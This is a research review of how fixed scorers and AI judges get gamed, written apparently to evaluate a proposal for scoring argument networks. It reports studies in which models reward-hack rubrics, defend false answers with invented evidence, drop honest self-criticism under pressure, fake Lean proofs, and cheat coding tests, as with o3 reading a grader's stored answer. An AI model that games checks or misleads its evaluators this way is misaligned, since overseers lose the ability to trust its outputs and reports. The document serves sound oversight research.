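Operators can also look for gaps before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one AI writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another AI then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

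In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the repaired rubric also checks its location.

They measured rubric quality by how often the better of two answers scored higher. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1%, 3.1 points above the best competing method and 7 points above unrepaired rubrics. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. The gain came from better criteria, since the average number of criteria barely changed.

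The attacking AI had to write the bad answers for the repairs to help much. When it only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. This is a reason for Barstad's operators to have AIs build at least some contradictory networks instead of relying entirely on bets about whether AIs could build them. The repairs also depend on the judge that confirms defects and on the attacker, since a stronger attacker might find gaps that this one missed.

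### Which weaknesses does training find?

A scorer may have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how models exploit weaknesses by planting known biases in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an answer's normal score if it contained a particular feature, such as certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. Because they recorded the normal score separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

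Reward hacking appeared in six of eight settings when a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with four planted biases on two datasets. It began between steps 68 and 478. The model tended to exploit a feature earlier if it already occurred more often in good answers, since training then reinforced both together. On the instruction-following data, for example, the favoured words took hold at step 116 and self-praise only at step 478. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

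*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) predicts which weakness a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model produces a type of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. A flaw that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time produces 1.2 undeserved rewards per 100 answers. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time produces 0.9, so the model should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it.

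They tested this on mathematics problems with judges that compared a model's answer with the correct one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never produced the relevant bad answers on its own, so they first fine-tuned it on data that included them at controlled rates. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the main experiment's 36 training runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that flaw in only 6.

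Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. On a hard problem, a bad answer that passes may be the only one rewarded, so the model learns more from it. An AI assigned to argue for a false claim would be in a similar position, because it has no sound argument that could earn the reward instead.

The early advantage of common flaws may not last. In four runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model first exploited a common flaw even though the judge accepted a rarer one more often. In three of those runs, the rarer flaw had become dominant by step 300. Over a long search, how often the judge accepts a flaw may matter more than how often the model produces it at first. So the fact that today's models rarely produce a certain misleading step would be only weak evidence that Barstad's AI wouldn't use it.

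A scorer's error rate can also change as the writer improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work on verifiers, systems that check whether an answer is correct. It reports that one verifier, given no correct answer to compare against, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also concludes that random errors mostly slow training, while errors a model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. The same could happen to Barstad's predictors if operators test them only on human-written steps.

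### Steps and the comments on them

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) introduces a task, Word Chain, that comes close to a small argument network. A model connects two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair must occur in a common phrase. The model must also list every reason it can find why a pair might be invalid. A grader reads the chain and these comments, then judges each pair.

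An honest comment can therefore lower the model's reward. In one example, the model linked "deep" to "down" and "down" to "nowhere", then admitted that "down nowhere" wasn't a standard phrase. Under pressure to score well, models stopped giving such criticism and declared their links valid, which could raise the score even if the links were no better.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found similar behaviour in ordinary rubric training. The model increasingly wrote that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation required by the prompt, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. Scores fell when the judge had to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion.

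Barstad's templates should block this particular trick because they leave the AI no space to comment on how good a step is. To calculate what they treated as the true reward, Biddulph and Carroll similarly removed the comments before judging the chains.

They also found a way to make some tricks visible. They had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to earn a higher score, instead of changing the first model's weights. When the new instructions led to frequent reward hacking, the instructions often described the trick in plain language, and deleting that description reduced the hacking. This could help operators find weaknesses in a scorer, but it works best for tricks that fit into a written instruction. A misleading argument might depend on a technical detail that no general instruction mentions.

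### Learned verifiers of written proofs

A scorer of mathematical proofs has to consider whether the reasoning holds, so it is closer to Barstad's scorer than a rubric is. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to score proofs and then trained a proof writer against it. Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The scorer learned to list a proof's problems and predict its mark, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the predicted mark and the mathematicians' mark.

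That reward also had a loophole, because the verifier could get full reward on a bad proof by predicting the right mark and inventing flaws to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding its verdicts to the reward raised the average quality score of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its marks less accurate. But those scores came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are only a proxy for the reports' actual quality.

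The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's mark for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment. Here is what it could earn in three cases:

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | accurately reports the fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| 0 | claims the proof is complete | 0 |
| 1 | accurately calls the proof complete | 1.00 |

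The scheme encourages honesty only about errors that the verifier can catch. Admitting a flaw that the verifier has found scores higher than denying it. But a false proof can also earn 1.00 if the verifier misses the flaw both when it marks the proof and when it checks the self-assessment.

Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier between rounds on new proofs that were hard to check, so it changed as the writer improved, unlike Barstad's scorer. For the hardest problems, they kept a pool of candidate proofs and refined them until one passed 64 separate checks or they reached 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The system solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

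These results show that training against a learned verifier can produce real proofs, and every fully solved problem had a proof that passed the 64 checks. The results don't measure how often a false proof would pass, because contest problems have correct solutions and nobody assigned the system a false claim to defend.

Several later projects used fixed verifiers. One of them, *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a fixed grader that marked each proof from 0 to 7. For each problem, the grader had a marking scheme that listed the milestones of a good proof and common mistakes. Training scores and scores on separate proof benchmarks rose together. The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 57% when it could reason for much longer. Nobody would have a list of the right milestones for a new safety argument,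 so Barstad's scorer would have to work without one.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 to judge complete proofs as pass or fail. This judge could catch gaps that checking only the final answer would miss, but the paper describes it as "more vulnerable to judge artifacts". The team filtered out inputs that might earn a reward through odd formatting.

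Checking a proof several times can make a verifier stricter. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a proof passes only if all eight separate checks accept it. If the checks are independent, a flaw that the verifier misses half the time gets through all eight only 0.4% of the time. But a flaw that it misses 99% of the time gets through 92% of the time, and a search for passing proofs will favour such flaws. Repeated checking also rejects more correct proofs, since one with a 95% chance of passing each check has only a 66% chance of passing all eight.

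These verifiers judge an entire proof, but Barstad wants a judgement of each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) comes closer to this. It used Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, and trained verifiers on the labels. With the same training budget, these verifiers did better than ones trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. They also helped select better proofs, but the paper only suggests using them as a training reward. The faulty steps came from one AI's mistakes, so the verifiers may miss other types of error.

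Even training on computer-checked proofs can go wrong if the software around the checker has gaps. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs in Lean. Its pass rate surged around step 80 of training because it had learned to produce fake proofs that passed the developers' tests. The developers added a stricter inspection of each proof's structure and resumed training from step 80, which largely suppressed the cheating. The repair was easier because the standard was exact, as with the rule for factoring 97.

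### Training for human approval

Barstad's scorer would predict human judgements, and training a model against such predictions could produce arguments that mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model is trained against a reward model that predicts people's ratings.

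In one task, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the few simple tests that human evaluators usually wrote. They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

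Human approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model built for story questions, and by 18.3 points for programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and subtle errors about cause and effect, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

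Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the story experiment. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model that wrote the answers received so little of the story that in about 86% to 88% of cases it lacked the information to answer correctly. On the programming task, the setup also cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

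Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, this time giving both models enough text, using a newer language model and making some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer language model and restored the missing-text problems, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text alone can't explain the original result.

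The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation, since judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids. Chandna's team reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. Their criticism makes the 2024 figures poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. They don't dispute that training for human approval can create incentives to mislead.

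The disputed experiment is still a useful example of a scorer that can't distinguish true answers from false ones. In the corrected version, the model could score higher by finding the right answer. An AI told by Barstad's operators to defend a false claim doesn't have that option, so it might behave more like the model in the original version. However, Barstad's reviewers would have better conditions than Wen's evaluators, with perhaps an hour to check a single small step and definitions of its terms.

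### Can operators see the problem in the training record?

Most of these studies detected reward hacking with a reference score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that if the verifier is fixed and operators have no other information about which answers are correct, they can't always detect reward hacking from the training record.

The argument compares two situations. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted answers are wrong, and training makes the wrong ones more common. The verifier gives the same rewards in both situations, so the model receives the same updates and writes the same answers. A monitor that reads only the record must reach the same conclusion in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

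Practical warning signs can still work on particular systems. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank while training improved the model. With a weak judge, it stopped shrinking or widened again around when the reference score peaked. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that peak. The method relies on the model writing good answers when it sees the rubric. It did so in the runs where they checked, but a misleading rubric could lead it to write bad ones.

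High-scoring arguments for both sides of a claim would give operators some of the missing information, because they would show that at least one accepted answer is wrong. The impossibility proof depends on a possible situation in which every accepted answer is correct, and two contradictory answers can't both be correct.

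## How often do scorers accept arguments for both sides?

Researchers could look for such pairs without building Barstad's full scheme, because the test works with any fixed scorer of arguments. It needs four things:

1. A set of claims, each paired with one that contradicts it.
2. Equal effort on both sides, meaning the same AI, the same amount of search or training, and the same incentive to succeed.
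3. A separate score for each argument, from a scorer that doesn't see the rival argument.
4. A count of the claims on which both arguments pass a threshold chosen in advance.

None of the studies examined here meets all four conditions. Even if a study reports how often a scorer accepts arguments for the true side and how often it accepts arguments for the false side, those two rates may not show how often it accepts both for the same claim. Suppose an AI gets a passing argument for the true side of 90 claims out of 100, and for the false side of 30. Only 10 claims lack a passing argument for the true side, so both sides pass on at least 20 claims and at most 30. If the true side passes on only 60 claims, both sides could pass on anywhere from 0 to 30. In general, if the two rates are a and b, the share of claims on which both sides pass is at most the smaller of a and b, and at least a +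 b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger.

Equal effort is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a model may refuse to defend false claims or do so half-heartedly.

### Contests with one winner

In many experiments, a judge reads arguments for both sides and picks a winner. Only one side can win, so the result can't reveal wiggle room. A judge that would score each argument 0.95 on its own still picks one winner, as does a judge that would score each 0.30.

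Having two advocates argue a case and then swap sides can show whether the verdict depends on who is arguing. If the judge favours x before the swap and not-x after it, the judge has endorsed contradictory conclusions about the same case, although on different arguments.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote ten arguments for each side of each case. Twenty model configurations acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument per side, from different advocates, and decided the case.

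The advocates argued randomly chosen sides, so a judge who ignored their skill would let each win about half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

This measure is the distance of either win rate from 50%. Across all pairs, the more successful advocate won an average of 58% to 70% of contests, depending on the judge. When the gap between advocates was widest, that advocate won 63% to 91%. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments, which has no legal significance, changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

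The number of separate points in an argument had a small and inconsistent effect. Five judges significantly favoured the advocate who made more points, three favoured the one who made fewer, and the other 12 showed no significant preference. The longer list's win rate ranged from 43% to 59%. A rule about length that helps with one predictor of human judgements might therefore do nothing for another. The judges' preferences also didn't closely match people's. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

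A smaller experiment by Suttle and Lillis comes closer to measuring how often judges accept both sides. Each judge first decided a case without hearing any argument, then received the case afresh with a single GPT-5.1 argument for the opposite result. The judges reversed their verdicts in 7% to 93% of trials. The reversal rate would equal the share of trials in which the judge accepts either side if an argument for the original verdict always preserved that verdict, but the experiment didn't test such arguments.

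Some of the reversals occur because a judge's verdict varies between runs. Without any argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a large reasoning budget departed from its most common verdict in 8% of runs, so the arguments may have had no effect on its 7% reversal rate. This variation can't explain the 93% rate of Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, which gave its most common verdict in 94% of runs without an argument. However, appeals that split expert judges probably exaggerate the problem, since each side may have a respectable case.

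This experiment also shows that contests can be misleading about how easily a judge is persuaded. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges in the contests, but a single opposing argument reversed its verdict 82% of the time. It seems to have been bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so the advocates' skill made little difference when it heard both sides.

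### Advisers who must defend a given answer

Consultancy experiments avoid the problem of a single winner. One adviser, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time. The judge may ask questions before choosing an answer. Michael and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023 as a baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

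Two later studies measured accuracy before and after the judges heard the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used statements about 10 unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser.

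| Claims and judge | Accuracy with a consultant | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, people | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology, people | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Science and technology, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

In the second row, the people who saw a debate started 10 points behind those who met a consultant, so the final difference of about 9 points is a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point gain. Among other model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Expanding panels of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference, which suggests that adding predicted reviewers may not help Barstad's scorer much.

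Accuracy with a consultant says surprisingly little about wiggle room. If judges accept a share a of right advice and a share b of wrong advice, and both kinds are equally common, their accuracy is

(a + 1 − b) / 2

A judge can be right half the time by always believing the consultant, which means accepting both sides of every claim, or by never believing the consultant, which means accepting neither. The human judges' accuracy of 48.8% is therefore compatible with almost anything between these extremes. Claude Sonnet 4's 76.6% is more informative because it implies that the model accepted arguments for the correct side about 53 percentage points more often than arguments for the incorrect side. It can't have accepted the correct side more than 100% of the time, so it accepted the incorrect side at most 47% of the time, and both sides could have won on no more than 47% of the claims.

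The exact figure may be recoverable from the data Carro and colleagues published. They ran the consultant on each statement of a pair in separate sessions, so for a model judge, someone could match the sessions and count the pairs in which the consultant won both times. This wouldn't work for individual human judges, because each person took part only once.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy may look artificially weak if the consultant has to defend an assigned answer it wouldn't endorse. They instead let a model solve a coding or logic problem and defend its own answer, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by lowering the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The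 critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections.

Their design is more realistic for an assistant that normally gives its best answer. But measuring wiggle room requires forced advocacy, because the question is how well an AI can defend whichever side the operators give it.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the prover, to defend both right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The prover was trained to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would score highly, with correct answers in its "helpful" role and wrong answers in its "sneaky" role. Each role came up half the time, and the verifier scored every solution separately.

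The reward for a solution depended on how its score compared with the average score of the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the score was no higher than the average, the reward was −1. If it was higher, the reward was the difference when the solution's correctness suited the role, and minus the difference when it didn't. For example, if the average was 2 and a sneaky prover's solution scored 5, the reward was 3 for a wrong answer and −3 for a correct one.

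At the start of each training round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, using the known answers to label them. They then froze the verifier while they trained the prover. This made the verifier a fixed scorer within each round, with equal effort on both sides.

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions came to score at least as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. This is strong evidence that equal training can erase the advantage of being right. But Kirchner and colleagues reported only averages, which don't show whether right and wrong answers scored high on the same problems. The sneaky prover might have done well on some problems and the helpful prover on others. They could measure wiggle room by setting a passing score and counting the problems on which both provers reached it.

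The verifiers became harder to fool after retraining. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked them with separate provers that played only the sneaky role. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Those with a hundredth withstood every such attack after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps. Barstad's operators could also revise a scorer between searches, but they wouldn't have an answer key for claims that nobody can check.

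A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. This may be because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which measures how readily model judges change their verdicts, similarly found that Claude Opus persuaded itself more effectively than other models, though not every model showed this pattern. Building a scorer's predictor from the same model that writes the arguments may therefore be risky.

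Human checkers with 45 seconds per solution became more accurate on the helpful prover's work as the rounds went on, and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it is correct, arguments that fool a small verifier may also fool hurried people.

### Proofs of false theorems

Some mathematical claims are definitely false, and *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used such claims to measure mostly how often models write bad proofs, rather than how often graders accept them. The researchers altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement, then gave them to 11 models. GPT-5 did best, writing a supposed proof for 28.5% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.1%.

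The judge in this study had both the original problem and the altered one. It only had to recognise whether the response claimed to prove the altered version, so the percentages don't measure how many proofs would have fooled anyone. If a grader without the original accepted 40% of GPT-5's false proofs, for example, the model would get a false proof accepted for about 11% of the statements.

In one experiment, two models each wrote four responses to a problem, then chose one by judging their own responses in a knockout tournament. This reduced the rate of false proofs by only 5 and 8 percentage points, far less than if the models had chosen an honest response whenever there was one. They often preferred the false proof. This result only hints at how often a scorer would accept false proofs, because a tournament picks one winner and doesn't measure how many false proofs would pass if judged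 alone.

Petrov and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the negation of each false statement, and it attempted to do so 97.7% of the time. In the main experiment, it wrote proofs for 55.5% of the false statements. Together, these rates imply that it argued for both a statement and its negation on at least 53% of the problems. This figure measures how often the model wrote arguments for both sides. Giving both arguments to a grader that didn't know the answers could have measured how often a scorer accepts both.

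Newer models make far fewer false claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a successor in which models try to prove research claims that recent papers have refuted. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in its 168 responses. In 77 it called the statement false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't prove it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, still sometimes claimed false proofs.

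That is excellent for mathematicians who use these models, but it doesn't make graders harder to fool. Astra stops when it can't find a proof, while Barstad assumes an AI that keeps looking for whatever scores best. BrokenArXiv's grader is also told that the statement is false, so it never has to find the flaw in a proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues suggest a harder benchmark that would come close to the right design. They would write open problems and their negations in Lean and ask a model to prove either one. If the model instead proved both, operators would know that the checking software or Lean's foundations had a fault.

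### Training models to persuade

A model's persuasiveness and accuracy can rise together for a while. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to convince a weaker, frozen judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Accuracy on unseen problems started slightly below 67% and peaked at about 73%. It then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

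Adding a critic largely prevented the decline. The critic argued that the solution was wrong and received one minus the writer's reward. If six of the eight votes favoured the writer, the writer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed close to that level for much longer.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all prompts, presumably including many with correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. So training could lead the same frozen judge to accept wrong solutions when only the writer argued, and to reject nearly everything when a critic replied without a word limit. This looks a lot like wiggle room, although nobody counted the problems on which the judge would accept arguments for both verdicts.

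Accuracy fell more steeply when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether its answers were right or wrong. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, this training could push accuracy below 20%, again until the fourth round.

Other persuasion research doesn't measure accuracy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to shift another model's opinion towards a given claim. Training raised the average shift over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. The gains mostly carried over to models it hadn't trained against, so it probably didn't just learn the quirks of one judge. The claims were matters of opinion, and Cheng and You didn't check whether the arguments became less truthful. The model also argued for only one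 side of each claim.

Instructions to the judge may reduce how often it accepts wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten models that judge answers accompanied by explanations. Telling the models to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. The effects varied by model, and the paper didn't test the judges against a writer that trained against the new instructions.

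### How close does each study come?

The table shows which parts of a direct test each study supplies:

| Study | Type of claim | Scorer | Effort on each side | Both-sides acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suttle and Lillis, contests | Disputed legal appeals | 20 model configurations | One argument per side, from different advocates | Impossible to measure with one winner |
| Suttle and Lillis, single arguments | Disputed legal appeals | 20 model configurations | One argument against the judge's first verdict, none for it | Not measured; a rough estimate is possible |
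| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultancy | COVID-19 facts | People | A consultant on a randomly chosen side | Accuracy alone can't determine it |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | Science and technology facts | People and Claude Sonnet 4 | Same consultant and number of rounds | Not reported; probably computable for the model judge |
| Elasky and colleagues | Answers to code and logic problems | Weaker models | The writer defends only its own answer | Not measured |
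| Kirchner and colleagues | Answers to school mathematics problems | Small trained verifiers | Equal training for right and wrong answers | Not reported; computable from scores for each problem |
| Petrov and colleagues | False competition theorems | A model that knows the original problem | Proofs of false statements; one model also tried the negations | Not measured; only writing is countable |
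| Dekoninck and colleagues, BrokenArXiv | Refuted research claims | A model that knows the claim is false | False side only | Not measured |
| Kenton and colleagues | Answers to mathematics problems | A frozen weaker model | A writer defends its answer, with or without a critic | Not measured |
| Cheng and You | Opinions | A fixed model | One side only | Not measured |

The easiest way to get a first estimate is probably to reanalyse the data from Carro and colleagues. But their consultant had only three rounds per claim and no training against the judge, so the result would be weak evidence about what a determined search could find. Repeating the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues with a passing score and a count for each problem would take more work but test the scorer much harder. The verifier would still score whole solutions to school problems rather than networks of separately judged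 steps.

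## Which other cases of gaming a fixed metric does this resemble?

People and AIs have been gaming other fixed metrics for years, though nobody has yet counted how often a scorer accepts arguments for both sides. Computer proof checkers have been much harder to game than the other metrics, but their recent bugs show how much work it takes to keep a fixed scorer sound.

### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the metric. The score rises when the boat hits targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the developers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Anyone watching could see that it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than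 human players did on average.

DeepMind (2020) uses this race to explain a hazard of rewarding an agent for progress before it reaches the goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, each position has a value and the agent earns the change in value when it moves. If four points on the course have values of 0, 10, 20 and 30, an agent earns 10 by moving from the second to the third and loses 10 by moving back. A full circle earns nothing overall because the agent ends where it started, assuming later rewards aren't discounted.

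This repair works because the developers can also reward the finish itself. Barstad's scorer similarly rewards signs of progress, such as clear definitions and steps that reviewers would approve, but the operators can't add a reward for being right, because they don't know whether the conclusion is true.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers often score coding agents by the tests their programs pass, hoping to get programs that do what the user asked. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 model gamed such scores. In one run, o3 had to make a program faster, but it searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. It gamed the score in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of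 mostly software tasks. METR thought one likely reason for the difference was that the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this kind of cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software repairs. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing.

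Those rates describe models from 2025, but the method is still useful. Success at an impossible task is evidence of a fault, as is success in arguing for a false claim, so nobody has to inspect each answer. Hiding the scorer would probably help Barstad less, because his AI searches for high scores and can learn from them how the scorer behaves.

*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* proposes replacing tests with machine-checked proofs. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so a billion tests would cover almost none of them, while a proof that the program is correct covers them all. A proof that the program is wrong can supply an input on which it fails. Both kinds of proof depend on a precise statement of what the program should do.

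### Essay graders

Automated essay graders predict the mark a human reader would give, which is close to what Barstad's predictors are for. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that produces grammatical nonsense from up to three keywords. Kolowich (2014), in *Writing Instructor, Skeptical of Automated Grading, Pits Machine vs. Machine*, reported that a commercial grader gave one BABEL essay 5.4 out of 6. Perelman exposed the grader's weakness by submitting essays he already knew were worthless.

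Long words and complex sentences often accompany good student writing, but a program can produce them without making an argument, so a scorer that rewards them can be gamed. This is an example of causal Goodhart, and a scorer that gave much weight to the form of an argument network would have the same weakness. A scorer that used predicted judgements about whether a step follows should be harder to game with nonsense, as long as the predictions stay accurate on unfamiliar text.

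The testing company ETS responded with a filter, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, ETS has also paired its software with a human reader and brought in a second reader when the two marks differ too much. The filter detects essays from one known generator, while a human reader can also notice new kinds of nonsense. Barstad's operators could add a filter for each trick they discover, but they couldn't add a human reader for networks that nobody has time to read in full.

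### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by letting people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It is meant to show which models people would find most useful. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed its records in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

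Publishing the best of several scores selects partly for luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will average about 20 points above the true value. Developers can also use data from past votes to tune a model to the voters' tastes, which raises its leaderboard rank without necessarily making it more useful elsewhere.

An AI that submits one argument network may likewise have run thousands of others through the scorer first, and even a log of every attempt wouldn't fully show how hard it had searched. The leaderboard collects new votes on the published model, so a lucky score tends to fall over time, whereas a fixed scorer gives a lucky network the same score every time.

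### Why proof checkers are harder to game

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean's verdict is a metric with two values, accept and reject, meant to certify that a theorem is true. An AI can put any amount of search into finding a proof that Lean will accept.

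People can't supervise that search by reading the results. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Hales contrasts this with the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026, which its AI wrote in 11 days.

The safeguard is the kernel, a small part of Lean that checks proofs after other software has filled in all the details. The other software can use shortcuts, guesses or an AI to find a proof, because in principle the kernel rejects any faulty proof that results. People have to trust the kernel and the machine it runs on, but not whoever wrote the proof. This is an extreme version of Barstad's plan to approve a few rules of inference and let a computer apply them.

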